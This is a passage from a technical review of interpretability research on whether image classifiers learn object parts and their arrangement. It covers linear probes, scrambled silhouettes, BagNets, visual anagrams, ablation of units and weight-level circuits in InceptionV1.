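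The combination of units matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of all the concepts with outlines in layer 5 of AlexNet, and for 91.6% in layer 1. The exceptions mostly had few training examples or covered less than 1% of the image, which puts parts such as eyes at a disadvantage. For parts as a group, accuracy peaked with the eight most important units and then fell. Fong and Vedaldi attributed the fall to the difficulty of fitting many weights to small regions, so eight is not an estimate of how many units the network uses for a part. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a version of the method with 16 units, the number Fong and Vedaldi recommended for objects.

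This method applies the probe to each position separately, without adding a spatial model as constellations and explanatory graphs do. The same weights have to work on images that were not used to train the probe. When they do, the examples of a part must have something in common in the layer's responses. However, the labels determine which examples are grouped together. If people had outlined only left-hand wheels, the probe would have been trained to distinguish them from right-hand ones.

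The weights also show that different concepts share units. One layer 5 unit was the best match for sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responded to the torsos of grazing animals. It would be a poor detector of any one of these animals, but combined with other units it could help identify all three.

### What training without class labels contributes

Fong and Vedaldi also compared AlexNets trained with and without human labels. Those trained with labels had learned from ImageNet's classes or from scene labels. The others had learned from tasks such as tracking objects in video or predicting the sounds that go with a picture. Combining units improved the results by a factor of two to four for the networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five or six for those trained without. They took this to mean that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more units. The comparison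 covers concepts of every kind, so the pattern may not hold for parts.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they applied their graph to a network trained to reconstruct and generate images. Its units were less stable in position than VGG-16's (0.194 of the diagonal against 0.140), and so were the patterns in its graph (0.107 against 0.064). But the networks differed in architecture as well as training, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to either.

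Recent work on finding parts without part labels mostly starts from transformers such as DINOv2, which learn from unlabelled images. Their patch features separate object parts and match them across images well enough for researchers to use them directly. Tomczyk and colleagues (2026) compared several such systems on photographs of birds, scoring how consistently a discovered part fell on the same region of the bird. Their own system scored 67.8, and the best earlier one scored 63.0.

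Training on class labels is therefore not the only way to learn features that distinguish parts. It is unclear from these results whether transformers do this better than convolutional networks, because the newer systems also differ in size, training images and grouping method, and some use extra labels. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found parts that agreed well with marked points on birds and faces, but their training labels included attributes such as the colour of a bird's wing. Such labels refer to parts but don't include their locations.

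### Information that the network may not use

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a part, but the network's classifier may not use that information. In the cat's eye example, the probe adds the disc and fur responses, but the next layer might use the fur response to recognise a cat and give the disc response a weight of zero. The probe would find the eye just as well, even though the eye had no effect on the label.

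Networks keep information that their labels do not require. Lenc and Vedaldi could estimate the angle of a cat's head from layer 5, although the correct label is "cat" at any angle. Information about eyes might also remain in a layer because training did not remove it.

The classifier that Simon and Rodner trained on image patches has the same limitation. Its higher accuracy shows that the patches help tell birds apart, but it is a new classifier that was given close-ups. The original network may have told the birds apart in another way.

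With enough weights and labelled examples, a probe may also locate an eye from the responses of random filters, so its success can have little to do with the network's training. A fair comparison would run the same probe on the same layer of an untrained network, but these studies of convolutional networks do not include one. Their comparisons between layers and with SIFT are only partial substitutes.

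### Context in a part's features

The responses at the position of an eye may reflect more than the eye. When Fong and Vedaldi trained probes to decide whether a photograph contained a concept anywhere, the weights for "dog" were closest to those for "muzzle" and "paw". This may be because muzzles usually appear with dogs, so a probe can detect a muzzle from the rest of the animal. When the probes had to outline the concept instead, the weights for "dog" were closest to those for "cat" and "horse". Requiring a location makes this shortcut less effective, but the surrounding face can still indicate where the eye is.

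Aniraj and colleagues tested whether the features that vision transformers compute for one part of a bird describe only that part. They trained linear probes to predict attributes, such as bill shape, from the features of one part at a time. If each part's features describe only that part, features from the head should predict bill shape much better than features from the wing. With DINOv3, a recent relative of DINOv2, features from the correct part scored an average of only 0.019 higher than features from the other parts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

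A small gap could arise without any mixing of features, since a bird with a black head often has black wings. When the researchers repeated the test with each part processed separately, so that no information could pass between parts, the gap grew to 0.070. For attributes of human faces, which depend less on one another, it grew from 0.036 to 0.266. The other transformers they tested in both ways showed the same pattern, so much of the information a probe reads at the wing came from elsewhere on the bird.

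Tomczyk and colleagues tested how much classifiers depend on this mixing. They took systems that present their decisions as based on evidence from separate parts, and encoded each part alone. The table gives accuracy on 200 bird species before this change, after it, and after retraining the last layers on isolated parts.

| Accuracy (%) | Whole image | Isolated parts | Isolated parts, retrained |
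|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |

The drop in accuracy before retraining overstates the loss of information, because an isolated part is an unfamiliar input, like a photograph full of grey squares. PDiscoFormer regained most of its accuracy after retraining, so its parts contained enough information to identify most of the birds. The other two regained much less.

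A different test left the systems unchanged and replaced one part's pixels with the average colour. This should have removed any evidence that came from the part itself, but the evidence attributed to the part was still 66% of its original level in PDiscoFormer and 84% in ProtoPNet. Most of the remaining evidence must have come from the rest of the bird.

Both studies concern transformers, which can exchange information between any two patches in a single layer. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring responses, so context spreads more slowly. But by layer 5 of AlexNet, a unit's window covers half the image, so a probe at the eye could also use information from the nose and ears. Long and colleagues have some evidence that the centre of the window matters most. When they averaged the image regions with the most similar responses, the colours agreed mainly in the middle.

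A direct test would be to train a probe to find eyes in ordinary photographs and then cover the eyes. If the probe still located them correctly, it would be relying on the surrounding face. The reverse test would keep the eye and remove the rest of the face, preferably with layer masking so that the mask's edge did not add a pattern. Running both tests on trained and untrained networks would separate what the layer has learned about eyes from what it has learned about faces.

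## Rearranging and removing parts

A probe can detect a dog's nose from a layer's responses, but it cannot show whether the network's classification depends on the nose being below the eyes. Experimenters can test this by moving the parts without removing any. If the network relies on how the parts are arranged, moving the nose above the eyes should lower the probability it assigns to "dog".

Recognising an object with hidden parts is weaker evidence that a network encodes structure than responding differently when parts are moved. A network that encodes how a car's parts are arranged should still recognise a car whose front wheel is behind a hedge, because the other parts are where they belong. But a network that detects parts and ignores their arrangement could recognise it too, since the doors, windows and back wheel all count towards "car".

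### Scrambled silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on silhouettes, which have no texture or internal detail. They chose six that the network classified correctly, with the right label among its top five: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They then rearranged the pieces of each silhouette, which changed its overall shape but kept most of its local edges.

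Five of the six labels stayed in the network's top five. "Shirt" dropped out, but "sweatshirt" was there. Ten people who saw each scrambled shape for one second named only 28% of them correctly, compared with 97% of intact silhouettes. (One passage of the paper gives 23%, but the scores for the individual objects average 28%.)

In the reverse test, the researchers kept the overall shapes but added jagged teeth to the outlines. The network got none of the six right, and the correct label ranked 96th on average. It often labelled them as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, probably because the teeth resembled fur. Ten other people still recognised 92% of these shapes after one second.

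Scrambling did have some effect on the network, which on average assigned the correct label 2.26 times as much probability for intact silhouettes as for scrambled ones. Top-five scoring hides this loss. It also makes the comparison with people uneven, because the network had five guesses and each person had one. One participant described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar. People may recognise an object's parts and still not call the scrambled version by the object's name, whereas the network has no separate label for a broken violin.

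Baker and colleagues concluded that the network uses "local contour features", such as the claw of a hammer, and not their overall arrangement. The claw is also a part that people have a name for, so the result counts against part structure but is compatible with part selectivity and use.

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had reached the more favourable conclusion that training on ordinary photographs makes networks sensitive to the shape features that matter to people. Their networks classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly. The two findings are consistent if the networks recognised distinctive pieces of outline. In another of Baker and colleagues' experiments, VGG-19 recognised 13 of 20 silhouettes of manufactured objects but only 7 of 20 animals. Tools and instruments often have a distinctive piece,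 while many animals differ mainly in their proportions.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature*, made a gentler change to animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette across the middle, mirrored the bottom half and rejoined the halves. These "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks, according to a trade-press summary, eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*.

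This manipulation leaves much of the arrangement intact. A bear's legs are still below its head, but they now point the other way. Lenc and Vedaldi found that nearly all of AlexNet's layer 5 units are invariant to mirroring, so a network could encode "head above legs" and still be unaffected by the change. The result is better evidence that networks are insensitive to whether the two halves face the same way than that they are insensitive to arrangement altogether.

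### Classifying from small patches

Scrambling tests ask whether an existing network ignores arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that have to ignore it. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which most of the 3 × 3 filters are replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so that no unit's receptive field is wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network calculates the evidence for each class separately at every position and takes the average:

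$$s_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} w_c\cdot\phi(x_p).$$

Here $x_p$ is the patch at position $p$, $\phi(x_p)$ is a list of 2,048 features, $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, and $N$ is the number of positions. The order of the terms doesn't change their sum, so the position of a patch makes no difference. Brendel and Bethge give the example of five unconnected wheels, which would provide more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

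With 17-pixel patches, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 80.5% of ImageNet's test photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, which each cover about 2% of the image, this rose to 87.6%. A network can therefore recognise most ImageNet classes without using the arrangement of distant parts, so high accuracy isn't evidence that it has learned that arrangement.

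The patches that mattered most were sometimes object parts, such as eyes and legs for animals and beaks for flamingos. For the tench, a large fish, the network often relied on fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A patch can also contain a small arrangement, such as an eye and a nose in a distant face, so BagNets ignore only the arrangement of things too far apart to fit in one patch.

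The success of BagNets does not show that ordinary networks work the same way. In one of several comparisons, Brendel and Bethge found that the class scores of BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches had correlations of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 with VGG-16's. However, any two accurate classifiers will tend to agree, since both give high scores to the right answer.

Researchers made a more informative comparison by testing whether other networks add up evidence as a BagNet does. In a BagNet, if covering one patch lowers the score for "dog" by 2 and covering a distant patch lowers it by 3, covering both must lower it by 5. A network that needs to see only one of the dog's eyes would break this rule. The researchers covered many separate patches, one at a time and then all together. For VGG-16, the separate effects predicted the joint effect well when the patches were more than about 30 pixels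 apart. Deeper networks, such as ResNet-152, showed more interaction between distant patches.

BagNets also identified regions that mattered to other networks. Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel BagNet ranked highest, about 13% of the image, and ResNet-50's average probability for its original answer fell to 0.26. When the best of four standard methods chose the squares, the probability fell only to 0.38, even though those methods had access to ResNet-50 itself. The networks therefore relied on many of the same regions, though they may have combined them differently.

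Finally, the researchers scrambled photographs with a texture synthesis algorithm, which builds a new image with similar local patterns but a different layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the new images are hard for people to recognise. The algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden responses, so the images may suit VGG-16 unusually well. It also fails for ResNets and DenseNets, so the finding is limited to one family of networks. Overall, VGG-16 behaves much like a bag of local features, and deeper networks do so less.

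### Texture or small shapes

BagNets could be recognising the shapes of parts or only textures such as fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) supports the texture explanation. Its test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People chose the shape about 95% of the time, whereas standard networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture in 70% to 80% of cases, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). If skin texture alone is enough for a network to answer "elephant", the network doesn't need to detect trunks or ears.

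Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "textures" also contained contours and pieces of silhouettes. A network that outputs "chair" for a boat with a chair texture may therefore be responding to pieces of chairs. The texture also covered the background, so the images contained more texture than shape. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

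Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They cut photographs into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the tiles, smoothed away texture while keeping the main edges, or removed colour. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

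| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% |

The researchers concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning shape at the level of parts. ResNet-50 with basic training lost little accuracy when they smoothed the texture, but lost most of its accuracy when they shuffled small tiles of the image. But the smoothing left some texture, so the experiment doesn't show that texture is unimportant.

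A bag of local features would also do worse with the 6 × 6 grid, because shuffling such small tiles destroys the parts as well as their arrangement. The large drop is therefore not clear evidence for part structure. A 33-pixel window fits at 192 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image. With a 3 × 3 grid, 128 of these positions do not cross a tile boundary, so (128/192)², or 44%, of the windows keep their contents. With a 6 × 6 grid, only 32 positions remain, and the share falls to 3%.

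The 3 × 3 shuffle is a better test of arrangement because its 75-pixel tiles can contain a whole ear or wheel. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy under this shuffle, so it could usually recognise an object from misplaced pieces.

But people kept 97%, even though they know where a dog's nose belongs. The photographs contained enough detail for people to recognise a dog from its parts, while the scrambled silhouettes did not. High accuracy on shuffled photographs therefore shows that an observer doesn't need the arrangement, but the observer may still know it.

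### The same pieces, a different animal

A test of whether a network knows how parts are arranged must make the right answer depend on the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues did this with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator produced each pair by refining both arrangements at once, so that each tile fitted into both animals.

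The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a network classifies both animals correctly. With nine animals, random guessing gives 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1%. A network that ignored the order of the tiles completely would score zero, because it would give both pictures the same label, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

| Network | Training | Both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
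| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Class labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Class labels | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Class labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | Class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a transformer | Unlabelled images | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer | Images paired with text | 77.8% |

Moving the tiles changes the patterns along their borders, and a network could in principle recognise the animal from these patterns alone. BagNets can use such patterns but scored close to chance, which helps to rule out this explanation. ResNet-50's 16.7% is therefore evidence that it is somewhat sensitive to arrangement beyond small patches, though far less so than the best models, which came close to people's scores.

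Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal responses to pairs of pictures. In every layer of ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles produced more similar responses than two wolves made from different tiles. ResNet-50's responses thus depend more on the tiles than on the object they form. In a high-scoring transformer, the early layers showed the same pattern, but the later layers responded more similarly to the two wolves.

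The score also depends on whether a network can recognise the pictures at all. They look like paintings in black on a grey background, so a network trained on photographs may fail on both members of a pair. Models that learned from images paired with text have probably seen more paintings, which could explain some of their lead. The comparison of responses is less open to this objection because it doesn't depend on the label.

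The tiles are also not parts in the usual sense, since a tile may hold half an ear in one picture and a piece of leg in the other. The researchers say that their test concerns the configuration of whole objects and does not directly examine how objects are composed of parts. The test shows that a network distinguishes layouts, but not that it represents one layout as "ears above eyes".

### Faces and natural joints

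Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested more familiar parts in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*. They restated known effects from human perception as differences between distances, then measured these distances in the layers of networks, including an untrained VGG-16.

One of these is the Thatcher effect. If someone turns the eyes and mouth of a face upside down, the result looks grotesque. When the whole picture is then turned upside down, the change is hard to notice. Let $d_{\text{up}}$ be the distance between a layer's responses to the normal and altered faces when both are upright, and $d_{\text{inv}}$ the distance when both are inverted. The index is

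$$\frac{d_{\text{up}}-d_{\text{inv}}}{d_{\text{up}}+d_{\text{inv}}}.$$

Distances of 6 and 4 would give an index of 0.2, and equal distances would give zero.

This is a good test of whether a part's effect depends on its surroundings. The upright and inverted pairs each contrast a face with upright eyes and one with upside-down eyes, in opposite orders, so a bag of small eye and mouth detectors should produce the same difference within each pair. A positive index suggests that the response to the eyes depends on the face around them, although a single template for a whole upright face would also produce one.

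In the VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the index was positive in the later convolutional layers but slightly negative at the end of the network. In a similar network trained to recognise people, it rose steadily and stayed high. The untrained network showed no effect, so the sensitivity came from training, and training on faces produced much more of it than training on ImageNet.

*Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* supports this finding. It found that two face-recognition networks with quite different designs detected changes to both facial features and their configuration. Such networks learn from labels that name people, so they are the best evidence so far that a network can learn part structure without part labels.

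The results for other objects were less favourable. People find it harder to distinguish an intact object from one broken at a natural joint than from one broken elsewhere. Jacob and colleagues tested whether natural breaks also changed the networks' responses less. In VGG-16, natural breaks produced the smaller change in some middle layers but the larger change in later layers. The untrained network did not show this reversal. The final layers of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets did not show the human pattern either.

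The researchers also used large shapes made up of small ones. People notice a change in the large shape more readily than a change in the small ones. The untrained VGG-16's responses also changed more when the large shape changed, but the trained network's responses changed more when the small shapes did. The researchers suggested that distinguishing similar classes, such as breeds of dog, might favour local details. *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, which compared networks with brain activity, likewise found that the networks' higher layers grouped artificial objects mainly by local shape.

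### When parts are hidden

When a square covers part of a disc, people tend to see a complete disc behind it, and they find this display similar to one with the two shapes side by side. Jacob and colleagues found no such similarity in the final layer of any network they tested, trained or not. The networks' responses followed the visible outlines, which changed when one shape covered part of the other. But a network may not need to complete a hidden wheel to recognise a car.

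Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested recognition itself. They compared ordinary networks with a model that explicitly represents which features belong at which position. It keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary network but replaces the fully connected layers with a set of spatial templates for each class, covering different viewpoints. At every position, the model also considers the possibility that something else is in front of the object. In simplified form, the score for a class is

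$$\sum_p \max\big[\ell_p(\text{object}),\;\ell_p(\text{occluder})\big],$$

where $\ell_p$ measures how well each explanation fits the features at position $p$.

Suppose a hedge hides one of four regions of a car. These invented scores show how the occluder option can correct the answer. Scores closer to zero are better.

| | Three visible regions | Hidden region | Total | Total with an occluder score of −4 |
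|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −1 each | −10 | −13 | −7 |
| Lorry | −2 each | −5 | −11 | −10 |

The occluder option limits the penalty for the region hidden by the hedge, so "car", which fits every visible region better, scores higher than "lorry". Without this option, the hedge makes "lorry" score higher.

In tests on vehicles with artificial covers and photographs of objects that were naturally partly hidden, the ordinary networks lost much more accuracy under heavy occlusion than the compositional model did. This was true even when the ordinary networks had trained on partly covered objects and the compositional model had not. The compositional model could also locate the covers. It learned from class labels but no part labels.

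This shows that an explicit arrangement of parts can help, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks lack one. The compositional model benefits from both its spatial templates and its way of discounting hidden regions, and a bag of part detectors that ignored unfamiliar patches might gain much of the same benefit. The ordinary networks' failures also have several possible causes, including unfamiliar mask edges that affect their responses. The result is still evidence against the stronger claim that training on class labels automatically gives a network a flexible, part-by-part description that still works when some parts are missing.

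Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, proposed a direct test of the features. Take a photograph $x$ and a mask $m$ that keeps one component and blacks out everything else. A layer $f$ is compositional if

$$f(m\cdot x)=p(m)\cdot f(x),$$

where $p(m)$ is the mask resized to fit the layer's grid. The left side gives the features of the component on its own. The right side gives the features at the same place when the whole picture is present. If the component is a wheel, for example, its features should be the same with and without the car.

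Stone and colleagues trained networks to come closer to this condition. They ran copies of a network with shared weights on the whole image and on masked versions, and penalised differences between the copies' features inside each mask. This made the responses more localised and improved object recognition in their tests. However, the training used outlines of the components, which were mostly whole objects in a scene, so the results don't show what networks learn from class labels alone. The improvement suggests that ordinary training had not already satisfied the condition.

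The condition is both too easy to meet and too strict. Raw pixels satisfy it perfectly, and so does a layer that always outputs zero, although neither contains part detectors. But a layer that responds to an eye differently in an upright and an inverted face fails it, even though this sensitivity may be a sign of part structure. A network could meet the condition in one layer and show this sensitivity in a later one, by first encoding each part independently and then combining the parts by position.

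### Does the network need the arrangement?

Networks with the same design can score very differently on these tests depending on how they were trained, so a result from one network may not hold for others. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its original accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, up from 28%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from training on altered images that resemble shuffled ones. ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% on anagrams when trained on class labels and 77.8% when trained on images and text, although the two versions had similar accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%).

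Convolutional networks can therefore encode part structure. But the usual claim is about networks trained on ImageNet's class labels. BagNets offer a simple explanation for the weak results there, since they can mostly predict the labels without using the arrangement of parts. Recognising a person is different because everyone has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and the distances between them help to tell people apart.

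A network may also encode an arrangement of parts that its classifier does not use, which Baker and colleagues call the "latency problem". In VGG-16, for example, the Thatcher effect appeared in the later convolutional layers but disappeared by the end of the network. Tests that measure only the labels a network assigns, such as those with scrambled silhouettes, would not detect this information.

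Another objection is that scrambled shapes, anagrams and Thatcher faces are unlike anything in the training data. Jacob and colleagues reply that people respond sensibly to artificial displays, often without having seen them before. It is fair to hold a model of human vision to that standard, but less fair when the question is what a network does with ordinary photographs.

The objection also applies more to failures than to successes. An unfamiliar image can easily make a network fail, so the results with jagged outlines, anagrams and covered parts are all open to it. But when VGG-19 still ranks "camel" among its top five of 1,000 labels for a scrambled camel, the pieces must have provided enough evidence without their usual arrangement.

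## Switching off units and reading the weights

Scrambled silhouettes and visual anagrams test a network on pictures unlike any in its training set. Researchers can avoid this problem by using unaltered photographs and changing the network instead. If they switch off a unit and the predicted label changes, the network was using that unit. They can also read the weights between two layers, which show how the network combines the responses of units in one layer to produce the response of a unit in the next.

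Pictures of a unit and matches with labelled parts cannot show whether later layers use that unit. A perfect wheel detector would pass both tests even if later layers did not use its output.

### Removing the units for one kind of scene

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed units from a VGG-16 trained on 1.8 million photographs to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and bedrooms. They first matched its units to concepts, much as in Network Dissection and with the same 4% cutoff for overlap, except that a separate trained network, rather than people, outlined the concepts. The table gives the number of different concepts that at least one unit matched.

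| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two before the last convolutional layer | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Last convolutional layer | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of parts peaks two layers before the number of objects, as one would expect if the network built objects out of parts. But the peak is slight, and the main change between the two layers is that the number of objects nearly doubles.

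The researchers also defined "part" broadly, counting the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as well as named parts such as heads. With 335 kinds of object, halves would make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts on their list. A unit that matched a "part" may therefore have matched the lower half of a car rather than its wheels.

To test whether the network relies on a unit, the researchers set the unit's whole map to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how accurately it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing would give 50%. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when each was removed, then removed units in groups. These are the results for ski resorts.

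| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | Naming all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network never mistook another scene for a ski resort, the 53.5% would mean that it still recognised only 7% of ski resorts. Across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for each scene lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The network relies on about 4% of the layer's units for most of its ability to recognise any one scene. The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and measured the loss of accuracy on other photographs. The removal experiment on PASCAL-Part's objects lacked this precaution.

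The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network had no labels for these things, so this is good evidence that it uses detectors it learned on its own. However, these are components of a scene rather than parts of an object, so the result supports detectors for wheels and muzzles only by analogy. The researchers also chose which units to remove by their effect on the answer, not by what they matched, so the experiment does not show how much the units for the 22 kinds of part contribute.

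The same study examined networks that generate pictures and learn without labels. In one layer of a network that generates kitchens, 41 units matched object parts and 19 matched whole objects. In a network that generates churches, the researchers forced 20 "door" units to respond strongly at a chosen place. A door usually appeared if the place was on a building, but almost never if it was in a tree or the sky. Whether the later layers draw a door therefore depends on what surrounds it. But a generator has to draw every part in a plausible place, while a classifier may be able to name the scene without representing where the door belongs.

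### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average response to all the other classes. The index is 1 if only one class excites the unit and 0 if all classes excite it equally. They then switched off one unit at a time and measured how much worse the network did overall.

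Selective units were no more important than others. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing more selective units tended to do less harm (the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

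The two studies can both be right, partly because a unit can be selective for a part without being selective for a class. Suppose five of ten classes have wheels. A unit that responds with strength 6 to bicycles and 0 to everything else has an index of 1. A unit that responds with strength 6 to all five wheeled classes and 0 to the rest averages 24/9, or 2.67, over the other nine classes, so its index is only 0.38. This second unit detects wheels perfectly, and removing it could harm five classes instead of one. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found this kind of pattern. The units that matched concepts best were those that ranked among the four most important for many different scenes.

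This cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues repeated their analysis with mutual information and found that it did not predict importance well either. Mutual information measures how much a unit's response reduces uncertainty about the class. The wheel unit scores 1 bit and the bicycle unit 0.47, so this measure does not put shared detectors at a disadvantage.

The two studies also measured harm differently. Removing the 20 units for ski resorts nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. With 365 equally common scene classes, failing to recognise one class at all would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Overall accuracy can therefore fail to reveal that a unit is essential to one class.

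Redundancy can also hide a unit's role. If a network has two wheel units and needs only one, removing either changes nothing. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes later work that confirmed the result for single units but found that selectivity helped when many units were removed together. It also mentions a study by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones. Selectivity for features may therefore matter even where selectivity for classes does not. Morcos and colleagues raised this possibility about their own study, which did not measure selectivity for features.

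Removing units also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training, and report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that networks did not need to learn it and that learning it sometimes impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports, however, that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training set. Neither result concerns units for parts.

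The damage also depends on what replaces the unit's response. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average response hurt the CIFAR-10 networks more than setting them to zero. This makes sense for a part detector, since its response is normally zero when the part is absent. Setting a wheel detector to its average everywhere amounts to adding a faint wheel at every point of the picture. Some of the measured harm therefore comes from the method of removal, as with the colour of a mask.

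### How a car unit combines windows and wheels

Removing a unit shows that the network uses it, but not how earlier units produce its response. To find this out, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights of InceptionV1 in *Zoom In*. They call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit.

A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each earlier unit at each position it covers. A 5 × 5 filter thus has 25 weights for an earlier unit that responds to wheels. Arranged in a grid, these weights show where a wheel raises the later unit's response and where it lowers it.

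A unit in the second half of the network responds to cars. It takes input from units in earlier layers that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Olah and colleagues found that its filter gives windows more weight at the top and wheels more weight at the bottom. A simplified filter with two positions and invented weights shows the effect.

| Position in the filter | Window unit | Car-body unit | Wheel unit |
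|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a car produces a window response of 3 at the top, a wheel response of 3 at the bottom and a body response of 2 in both places. The car unit adds up

$$(2\times3)+(1\times2)+(1\times2)+(2\times3)=16.$$

If the windows and wheels swap places, the sum is −3 + 2 + 2 − 3 = −2, which the rectifier turns into zero. All the parts are still there, but the unit no longer responds. With weights of 0.5 for windows, 1 for the body and 0.5 for wheels at both positions, the sum would be 7 for either arrangement, and the unit would be part of a bag of features.

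Girshick and colleagues wrote this kind of filter by hand when they turned a deformable part model into a convolutional network. Here, the network learned it from training on class labels. The filter does not need every part to be present, because each part adds its own evidence. In the example, a car with its wheels hidden still gives 10.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) examined the same arrangement without choosing three earlier units in advance. For each position in the car unit's filter, they combined the weights for all the earlier units and made an optimised image of what that combination responds to. The images broadly showed windows above wheels. Voss and colleagues warn that such an image cannot represent a position where several very different things excite the unit.

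Spatial weights are more direct evidence of part structure than an invariance curve because they show how much each part contributes to a unit's response at each location. A layer that only measures texture can also produce an invariance curve. A researcher can use the weights to work out how the unit would respond to a car with its wheels on the roof, without making an image whose seams might affect the response.

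The architecture alone does not explain why the car unit responds more strongly to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, since a sliding filter treats all positions alike. But this interpretation depends on having identified the earlier units correctly, which is why Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, makes understanding the units the first step. If the "wheel" unit responds to any dark disc, the weights support only the weaker finding that the car unit responds more strongly to dark discs at the bottom.

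### How left- and right-facing dog heads merge

Another circuit in InceptionV1 spans four layers and concerns the direction in which a dog is facing. Olah and colleagues describe it as follows.

1. Some units respond to dog heads facing left, and corresponding units respond to heads facing right.
2. Over three layers, the network keeps these two pathways apart. Units in one pathway inhibit those in the other, which sharpens the difference between them.
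3. Some units respond to a head joined to a neck. Their weights favour a head on the side where it should be for that direction.
4. Finally, both pathways excite the same units, which respond to dog heads facing either way.

In the last step, the area where a head excites the unit extends to one side for left-facing heads and to the other for right-facing ones. The snout can therefore be at the same point in both cases, even though the heads lie on opposite sides of it.

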